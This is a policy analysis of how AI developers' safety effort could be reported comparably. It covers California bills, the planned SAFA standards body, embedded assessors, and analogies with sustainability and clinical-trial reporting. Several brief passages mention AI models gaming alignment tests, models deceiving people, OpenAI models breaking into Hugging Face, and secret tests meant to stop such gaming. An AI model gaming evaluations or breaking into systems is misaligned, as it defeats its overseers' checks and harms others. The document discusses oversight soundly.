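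The definition of risk reduction would matter just as much. Suppose the invented lab that gave 2, 6 or 12 of its 100 units to safety also used 100 units to serve customers. Under the same three definitions, it could report 1, 3 or 6 per cent of its total. If the state set a minimum of 5 per cent, the lab could meet it by counting RLHF as risk reduction. A legal minimum would give labs a stronger incentive to reclassify work than they have now, so the state should define what counts before it sets one.

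The bill would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion in a year on frontier research and development, including staff pay, and had trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies near the $1 billion threshold would therefore have to work out what they pay their researchers. Public reports from the companies covered would also include what their models can do and the results of staff surveys, but the reported safety share would count only computing power, not labour.

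Becker's proposal is one of two major AI bills that California lawmakers introduced that day. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the other, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by placing outside evaluators inside large developers and lowering the threshold for a frontier model to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but considers SB 27 much more aggressive. Several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have praised the bills in a personal capacity, although one at OpenAI had doubts about limiting computing power by percentage. Both bills may change a great deal before any vote.

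### Federal law could override the states

Congress could stop these state efforts before they produce any figures. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A separate bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, Newsweek reported. Moses adds that a Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others.

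SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting system if that system is at least as strict. The law also overrides rules on the same subject that California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so its drafters evidently saw the value of a single standard.

A national law could make comparison easier than a set of state laws, since every developer in the country would report to one body under one definition. But a federal version of SB 53 would also lack effort figures, and suspending state rules without equivalent federal reporting duties would again leave companies to decide for themselves what to report. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act in 2027 and courts held that it covered SB 27's monthly reports, the suspension would last until 2030, well after anyone was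 due to start checking those reports.

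## The planned standards body and outside assessors inside the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing their own body to set safety standards for the most capable models while legislators were working out what to require of AI developers. If such a body defined figures for safety effort and its members reported them, readers could compare developers without waiting for a new law. So far, the plans mostly concern tests, incidents and audits.

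### From an essay to a plan

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). He wanted industry to pay most of the cost so that the body could hire leading technical staff and afford the computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

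The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds on them would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The tests would cover subjects such as cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. The body would update them perhaps every three months, and would eventually write secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough.

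A writer in Lawfare had proposed a similar body in April, and Google had published its own version in June. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful". Within days, the Trump administration was considering a government-backed regulator that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that it was unclear who would fund it or which tests it would run.

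The government version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

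### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September). Other outlets have mainly repeated that report, so their articles add little evidence.

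| Subject | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between the three companies | They are working on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement |
| Name | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), still tentative | Unnamed sources |
| Launch | By the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Government oversight | None | Unnamed sources |
| Functions | Support for outside tests, rules on reporting incidents, standards based on earlier promises, qualifications for auditors | Unnamed sources |
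| Its own tests of models | Undecided | Unnamed sources |
| Membership | Undecided, with Meta and many open-source developers outside the first round | Unnamed sources |
| Enforcement | No details | None |

The working group was also discussing who might lead SAFA. Its list included Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, although the group had not yet approached everyone on it. Two possible scientific advisers have ties to the industry that SAFA would oversee. Beth Barnes founded METR, which evaluates models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but SAFA would also need senior people without such ties for outsiders to trust its figures.

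The White House has since obtained a separate, looser promise. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. A committee of each company's board would review progress reports on those controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The agreement includes Meta and xAI, which were not part of the reported SAFA talks.

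### How far the FINRA comparison goes

Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, as his model. FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that writes rules, examines firms, registers their staff and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that it also has something close to its own judges. The industry funds FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain for the Council on Foreign Relations.

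As reported, SAFA would copy FINRA's industry funding but not its federal supervision. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA and file regular financial reports on a standard form. It risks a penalty if it files false figures. SAFA's planned standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. A developer could therefore decline to answer a question about its safety staff, or leave SAFA.

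Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the White House controls. A president who calls warnings about AI "hoaxes" might well appoint regulators who ask few questions. But a body outside White House control could still depend on the companies that pay for it.

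The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called organisations like FINRA opaque and unaccountable. The 2026 article still supports creating one for AI, largely because the technology moves much faster than federal rulemaking.

### Whether SAFA would ask about effort

Hassabis mentions safety effort once, when he lists "providing sufficient resourcing for safety and security research" among the good practices that the body should encourage. He proposes no unit for measuring that resourcing, no minimum and no duty to report it, and without a figure nobody can judge whether a company's resourcing is sufficient.

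Turning companies' earlier promises into specific standards is the reported function of SAFA most likely to produce effort figures. For example, a standard for OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power would have to define the terms that OpenAI left open. However, the companies would choose which promises to include, and it would be easier for them to start with one they already keep, such as publishing a system card.

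SAFA could also collect some figures with little extra work through its support for outside tests. SecureBio published the dates on which it received each version of GPT-6.2, and SAFA could ask every tester for the same dates, along with the number of people, hours and attempts. Nobody has reported that SAFA intends to do this. On present evidence, it would deal mainly with how models behave, how companies report accidents and who may audit them.

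### Experts who would write their own rules

An advantage of self-regulation is expertise. The staff who run post-training know which hours and chips they can separate from other work, while outsiders mostly have to guess. OpenAI could explain what its chip-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra left out because its own staff had run the attacks. A regulator writing a definition alone might ask for a number that no company could produce from its records.

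An industry body can also move quickly. Hassabis's tests would change every few months, whereas independent checks under California's SB 27 would not begin until October 2028. Companies could start reporting hours of outside testing with their next models if they agreed on a definition, but three rivals may take as long to agree on one as a legislature would.

The companies also have an interest in lenient rules. In the 2025 transparency index, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned one of the 27 points available to them for disclosing computing power. They would now be deciding how much disclosure is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, which the three founded with Microsoft in 2023, set a precedent with guidelines on counting computing power that let companies leave out abandoned branches of development. 李 reported that a person who had worked with the forum doubted that SAFA would solve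 the problem either, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating an organisation.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Small developers have good reason to worry about rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. The exemption would help start-ups but limit what readers learn. IBM disclosed more than any other company in the index, but its models would probably fall below the threshold, so the common standard would not cover its figures.

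The absence of Meta and the Chinese developers is a bigger problem for comparison. Even if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported their safety hours in the same units, a customer choosing between Claude and a downloadable Chinese model would have figures only for Claude. The prestige of frontier status, which Hassabis hoped would attract developers, may not attract DeepSeek and Meta because they already have many users without it.

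OpenAI does not present industry standards as a replacement for law. Its head of global affairs says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI also backs Appia, a separate project to give national and international institutions a "shared technical language" (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). If SAFA, Appia and several governments each defined a safety test differently, developers would have more forms to fill in, and readers would find it no easier to compare developers.

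### Assessors with a desk at the company

The companies have moved faster on giving outside assessors access than on the planned standards body. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

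OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally. Each assessor has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

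Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside assessors cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. The missing pieces she listed include measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading labs to embed outside evaluators.

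Assessors could check some effort figures more easily than others. Someone with an employee's access could probably confirm how long a test ran, talk to the people who ran it and read the plans for it. The share of computing power spent on safety would be harder to check, because the assessor would need the chip logs and a rule for classifying each job. Anthropic has said it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such shares, so METR's staff are well placed to do this. Assessors may be unable to check annotators' pay, since ordinary employees do not usually see payroll records or vendors' invoices.

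OpenAI's assessors are in a less certain position. If the agreed scope covers only a model's behaviour, an assessor may have no right to ask how many people worked on its safeguards. OpenAI's choice of organisations also suggests that it mainly wants technical findings about models. All four could study whether a safeguard works, but a financial auditor might be better at checking a year's spending on it.

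Redaction could remove the numbers that an effort report needs. Both companies withheld their team sizes and how they divide their computing power from the transparency index, and either could call the same facts confidential if an assessor found them. Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions offers more protection, but how much depends on how it interprets "narrow". A delay is less harmful than a redaction, except to customers who have to choose a model at launch.

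METR has a presence in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could apply one definition of testing hours at both companies and publish the two totals together. Neither agreement was necessarily meant for this, so both companies would have to permit it, and METR would have to keep what it learned at one from reaching the other. But the same outsider would produce both figures using the same rule, without the long negotiation over a common form.

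### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence first

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that an auditor could prove or disprove. Their statements are too general, and no company covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. The science is also immature. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

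Cotra therefore wants developers and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone writes a standard. She gives three reasons. Companies need to know what their rivals do in enough detail to try it themselves, and they learn this mainly from public documents because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies need the same evidence to help set standards, and they are more likely to put safety ahead of speed because they gain less from rapid progress. Published methods also let readers judge the assessors, which makes it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

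Her own organisation, METR, has tried to work this way. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it investigated and published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra accepts that limited staff and trade secrets will always leave some gaps. METR carries out the kind of investigation she recommends, so she has an interest in the outcome, but a rule that assessors must show their evidence would expose METR to criticism too.

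The argument is about evidence of risk and applies only partly to effort. Cotra would probably not be satisfied by a total of chip-hours, because a rival cannot copy a safeguard just by knowing how much computing it took. But effort figures can be specific enough to check, which is an advantage by her own standards. An assessor with the right records can verify that 12 people tested a model for three weeks, whereas nobody yet knows how to verify that the model is unlikely to seize control. A standards body could reasonably choose effort figures as its first structured claim.

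She puts evidence first and standards later, but publishing evidence does not ensure that anyone writes a standard. Anthropic's detailed 2022 red-teaming paper was meant to encourage common norms, yet no one had the job of turning published material into a standard, and four years later each company still picks its own units. SAFA could do that job, if its members published enough for outsiders to challenge the result.

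### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a yardstick

A recent exchange shows how hard it is for rivals to agree even on a measure with an exact formula. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

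Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = 2<sup>*B*/*N*</sup>, where *B* = −Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

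Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This is probably because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab near the limit could keep improving its models that way.

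Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens, because the formula divides by the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with *B* equal to 4,000 bits, but one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their perplexities are about 8.4 and 5.7. The labs could solve this by dividing by characters instead, but they would still have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of everyone's training data.

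A measure of safety effort would be harder to agree on, since it has no formula and companies disagree about what it should include. Even so, Anthropic produced numbers within days of a rival proposing a specific measure, while disputing that measure's value. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A specific proposal from a competitor may lead a company to disclose more than the transparency index's questions did, at least when the answer helps the company's side of an argument.

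### Antitrust law and the limits of cooperation

The law limits what competing companies can agree on. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The allegation is unproven, and several executives agreeing in public is not the same as a contract. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about a standards body in which the same firms meet regularly.

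Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman said the work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position makes sense for a body like SAFA, because an exemption broad enough to protect every discussion of safety could also protect an agreement to keep smaller rivals out.

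The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. A joint limit on how capable models may become restricts what they can sell, which is close to the subscribers' complaint. A joint promise to spend at least a quarter of computing power on safety would also restrict how each company competes. An agreement to report last year's testing hours wouldn't restrict what they sell or how they compete, but detailed, current figures on chips could help rivals predict one another's plans. The companies could reduce that danger by reporting past periods in broad ranges, sending exact figures only to an outside assessor, and publishing the results to everyone at once.

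## How common reporting standards formed in sustainability and clinical trials

People in sustainability and medicine have spent decades trying to make reports comparable. Large companies publish sustainability reports on matters such as pollution and working conditions, at first by choice and increasingly because the law requires it. Allison-Hope and Wallace's advice to AI companies draws on their decades of work on these reports. Medical researchers have had a shared checklist for reporting trials since 1996, and a 2007 US law requires many of them to post their results. Both fields have measurements of how many organisations follow their reporting norms, which AI safety lacks.

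### Voluntary standards for sustainability

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), founded in 1997, writes voluntary standards for reporting a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011, wrote a separate voluntary standard for each industry, aimed at investors.

The accounting firm KPMG has surveyed sustainability reports since 1993. It looks at the 250 largest companies in the world and the 100 largest in each country it covers, which totalled 5,800 companies in 2024 (GRI, 2024). The table combines figures from KPMG's *World top companies improving on climate reporting* (2022) and *The move to mandatory reporting* (2024) with later or more detailed figures from ICAEW's *ESG reporting now business as usual for top companies* and Sustainability Online's *Percentage of large firms reporting on sustainability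 rises to 83%* (2026).

| Share of companies that | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a sustainability report (national top 100s) | – | 79% | 79% | 83% |
| Publish a sustainability report (world's largest 250) | – | 96% | 96% | – |
| Use GRI (national top 100s) | 63% | 68% | 71% | – |
| Use GRI (world's largest 250) | 75% | 78% | 77% | – |
| Use SASB (world's largest 250) | – | 49% | 56% | – |

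A voluntary standard can become normal practice among large companies, although GRI took more than 20 years to do so. In India, however, ICAEW reported that only 27 per cent of companies used GRI, while 89 per cent used standards from the stock exchange. The exchange's standards are probably more common there because a company needs the exchange's approval to sell shares.

Many companies use both GRI and SASB, so the shares for the two standards overlap. Two companies' reports may still be hard to compare if one followed only GRI and described its effect on a river, while the other followed only SASB and described the financial risk of a water shortage.

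### The ISSB and the legal mandates

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) set out to provide a common base for sustainability reporting. It belongs to the IFRS Foundation, which also oversees international accounting standards and has taken over the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board. In June 2023 the ISSB issued two standards. One covers sustainability risks and opportunities in general, and the other covers climate and requires companies to report specific figures such as greenhouse gas emissions.

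ISSB standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. S&P Global (2026) counted 21 jurisdictions that had done so by 1 January 2026. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 by 22 July, some of which let companies choose whether to use the standards. ESG Today's earlier *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* gave 36 because it included jurisdictions still taking steps towards adoption. Only 17 of them had settled their approach.

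Investors drove much of the move to common sustainability standards by asking for reports they could compare across borders. The international body for securities regulators endorsed the ISSB standards soon after publication. New Zealand has proposed replacing its own climate standard with a version of the ISSB's, partly because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as one market.

Several governments have since moved to weaken their reporting requirements. Brazil was due to make ISSB reporting compulsory for listed companies in 2026, but in June its regulator let them explain why they don't report instead of reporting. The European Union greatly reduced the number of companies that its reporting law covers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed withdrawing climate rules that lawsuits had kept from taking effect. All three cited the cost to companies. South Korea, by contrast,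 lowered its size threshold by two-thirds, so more companies will have to report from 2028.

Voluntary reporting has so far continued despite the retreat. Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite shifts* (2026) found that leading American companies were still publishing sustainability reports. A few companies may have stopped, since the United States was on KPMG's 2024 list of countries where all of the top 100 companies reported but is not on the 2026 list.

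There is less evidence on what a mandate adds. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of European companies that paid an outside firm to check their sustainability report rose 14 percentage points to 73 per cent. In the Americas it rose two points to 55 per cent. Europe's reporting law began to apply in those years and is a likely cause, but the two regions differ in many other ways.

The mandate did not make the reports alike. Under the European standards, each company lists the impacts, risks and opportunities it considers material. The first companies to report listed between 9 and 93, according to ESG News' *KPMG Finds 62% of First ESRS Reporters Set Net-Zero Targets* (2025). A bank and a chemicals firm should have different lists, but a tenfold range suggests that companies also interpreted the rule differently. Partnership on AI's draft for AI companies relies on the same principle of materiality.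 *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey by accounting bodies that found progress in several areas but also showed that companies around the world still use a mix of standards.

Companies all measure emissions in tonnes, but they also need a boundary that defines which operations to count. The revised European standards let a company count emissions either from the operations it runs or from those it controls financially. A company that operates a power station for another owner could include the station's emissions under the first method and leave them out under the second.

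### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors often rely on agencies that turn sustainability information into ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) examined why these agencies disagree. They obtained ratings from six leading agencies, along with all 709 indicators behind them, and compared the ratings of the 924 companies that all six had covered in 2014.

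The correlation between two agencies' sustainability ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. At that average, one agency's rating accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in another's. The correlation was lowest for ratings of governance alone, at 0.30. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then worked out how much weight each agency implicitly gave each category, by finding the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> that best reproduced its published ratings from its category scores *s*<sub>c</sub>:

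rating ≈ Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> *s*<sub>c</sub>.

This simple rule reproduced the ratings with 79 to 99 per cent accuracy, so the researchers could divide the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
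| Weight | Both include lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

Part of the measurement problem was that agencies which scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others too. This effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores.

The split depends on the researchers' judgement of which indicators measure the same thing. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with SASB's categories and again with 2017 data. The small share for weight is probably the safest finding, and it is also the most useful one for AI. If the same pattern holds for safety effort, agreeing on how to count staff and chip-hours will matter far more than agreeing on how an index should weight them against each other.

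Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators harmonise what companies disclose. In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings, because doing so would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. The two positions are compatible, since AI developers could report testing hours under one definition while the Future of Life Institute and the FMTI researchers continued to grade them differently.

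Disagreement between raters also gives companies less reason to improve. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had promised to use ESG information, but a company that gets a good rating from one agency and a poor one from another can't tell what investors will reward.

### The CONSORT checklist and the journals

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Readers need to know how the assignment was done, because a doctor who can guess the next one may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. In the early 1990s many published reports left this out. Researchers and journal editors responded in 1996 with CONSORT, a checklist of what every report of a randomised trial should contain, and they have revised it three times since. The checklist comes with a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, left it and were included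 in the final analysis.

CONSORT depends on journals, which can refuse to publish a paper. By 2012, more than 600 journals had endorsed it. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared papers in journals that endorsed the checklist with papers in journals that did not.

Journals that endorsed the checklist did better on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically clear. Their papers were 81 per cent more likely to explain properly how researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments. If 30 of every 100 papers in other journals did this, about 54 would in an endorsing journal. Their papers were also about 60 per cent more likely to explain how researchers chose the number of patients and how they produced the random sequence. The checklist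 made no difference to how well authors described the treatments, perhaps because they would have done that anyway.

Endorsement may deserve less credit than these figures suggest. None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to use CONSORT, and journals that endorse a checklist may already have stricter editors. Three of the five reviewers also led the CONSORT group. However, the review counted a journal as an endorser even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues called endorsement a weak intervention because journals were not giving authors a clear message about it. They also could not find out how many editors checked whether authors had followed the checklist. Journals that returned incomplete papers might have seen larger gains.

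Almost 30 years after the first version of CONSORT, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) cites extensive evidence that trial reports still leave out too much. Journals have always been able to reject such papers, but many seem to do so sparingly.

### A law that regulators rarely enforced

CONSORT doesn't help when researchers never publish a trial. Unpublished trials can make a drug look better than it is, because disappointing results are the most likely to go unpublished. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors, the companies or institutions that run trials, to post a summary of results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. The law exempts observational studies and the earliest drug trials, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains.

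People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, and the government published a rule to settle the matter only in 2016. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers every trial whose results were due by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 40.9 per cent had results reported on time and 63.8 per cent had them reported on time or late. The rate of timely reporting had stopped improving more than a year earlier. It was lowest for trials sponsored by the US government, at 31.4 per cent.

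A 2015 study had found that only 13.4 per cent of trials reported within a year, which suggests that the clearer rule helped. But that study included some trials that the law did not cover, so the real improvement was smaller. British universities had also registered many trials on the same American site, but almost none fell under the US law. About nine in ten of their overdue trials had no results there in October 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, even though the World Health Organization recommends posting them. Some of those results will have appeared in journals or elsewhere. Still, the US law, though poorly enforced, seems to have achieved much more than the recommendation.

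The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each unreported trial. With 1,523 trials unreported in September 2019, the possible fines came to over $15 million a day. Yet in July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance listed only eight formal notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more notices in October. The FDA had earlier rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

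DeVito and colleagues think weak enforcement probably explains the poor compliance. That is plausible but hard to prove, because there has been no period of strict enforcement for comparison. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. According to the campaign group TranspariMED (2026), most of their institutions had never heard from the agency before about the duty to report results. The FDA estimated that about 30 per cent of the trials probably covered by the law had no results, slightly below the 36 per cent in 2019.

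The FDA's commissioner suggested that some sponsors hide bad results on purpose. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who follow the agency, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The 2019 data fit the lawyers' account better. Government sponsors, which have no drug to sell, did worst, while sponsors with the most trials, which can afford staff for the job, had about 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. But once results were overdue, companies were more likely than any other kind of sponsor to leave them unreported, so some may well have been hiding them.

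### How far the comparison holds for language models

The clearest difference in AI is that it has no gatekeeper for disclosure. Researchers need a journal to publish a trial report and listed companies need an exchange, but a developer can sell a model without anyone approving its paperwork. Nature's review of DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, and DeepSeek chose to undergo it. Large customers could take on part of the gatekeeper's role. A national health service would have real influence if it required a completed form for every model it bought and rejected incomplete ones. The journals' record suggests that requesting the form without enforcing the requirement would achieve less.

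Stock exchanges and securities regulators may also become gatekeepers as AI companies sell shares to the public. The ISSB is already considering changes to six SASB standards for technology and communications because of AI. S&P Global's account of a July staff paper lists data governance, energy, water and minerals among its subjects, but not safety effort. The ISSB requires only information that could affect a company's finances, so investors would have to argue that safety testing could affect them. That argument is easier to make now that developers face lawsuits over harm to users. The ISSB also has a project on human capital, which might one day cover data workers.

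Disagreement over units does not have to prevent a common reporting standard. Clinical trials measure everything from blood pressure to survival, and CONSORT has never imposed a single unit on them. Its checklist covers what researchers did and what happened to every patient. A similar checklist for red-teaming could include the model version, the number of testers, their hours, their instructions and the number of attempts. A diagram could then show how many attempts the developer discarded, how many succeeded and how many of the successes it fixed. This approach would work much better for testing than for the share of a company's total computing power that goes to safety. The ratings study suggests that different counting methods would cause most of the disagreement about that share.

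Reporting is easier to oversee when there are few developers. The FDA had to pursue thousands of trial sponsors, many of them small and disorganised, whereas a regulator could contact every frontier AI developer in a day. These developers are also large enough to assign someone to reporting. But each missing company matters far more. If one drug company ignores the registry, readers lose a few trials out of thousands, but if Meta or DeepSeek doesn't report, they lose a large part of the market. Industry totals also hide individual companies' figures less well when the group is small. If a total covers three companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

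Fines for AI developers would need to be larger. A fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, could ruin a small biotech company but would hardly affect OpenAI or Google. The European Union's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is large enough to matter. Whether it deters developers will depend on the AI Office's willingness to impose fines, which the FDA went a long time without doing.

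The reporting schedule is the hardest feature to copy from either field, because AI developers release new models so quickly. Sustainability reports come out once a year, trial results are due a year after the main data are collected, and the last two versions of CONSORT were 15 years apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. If it had a year to report its testing of Fable 5, customers would get the figures in June 2027, long after most had moved to a newer model. Requiring the report on the day of release, as California already does for other information, would avoid this delay. Developers could also report a company-wide total every three months. That total would include safety work shared by several models, so developers would not have to assign each hour to a single release.
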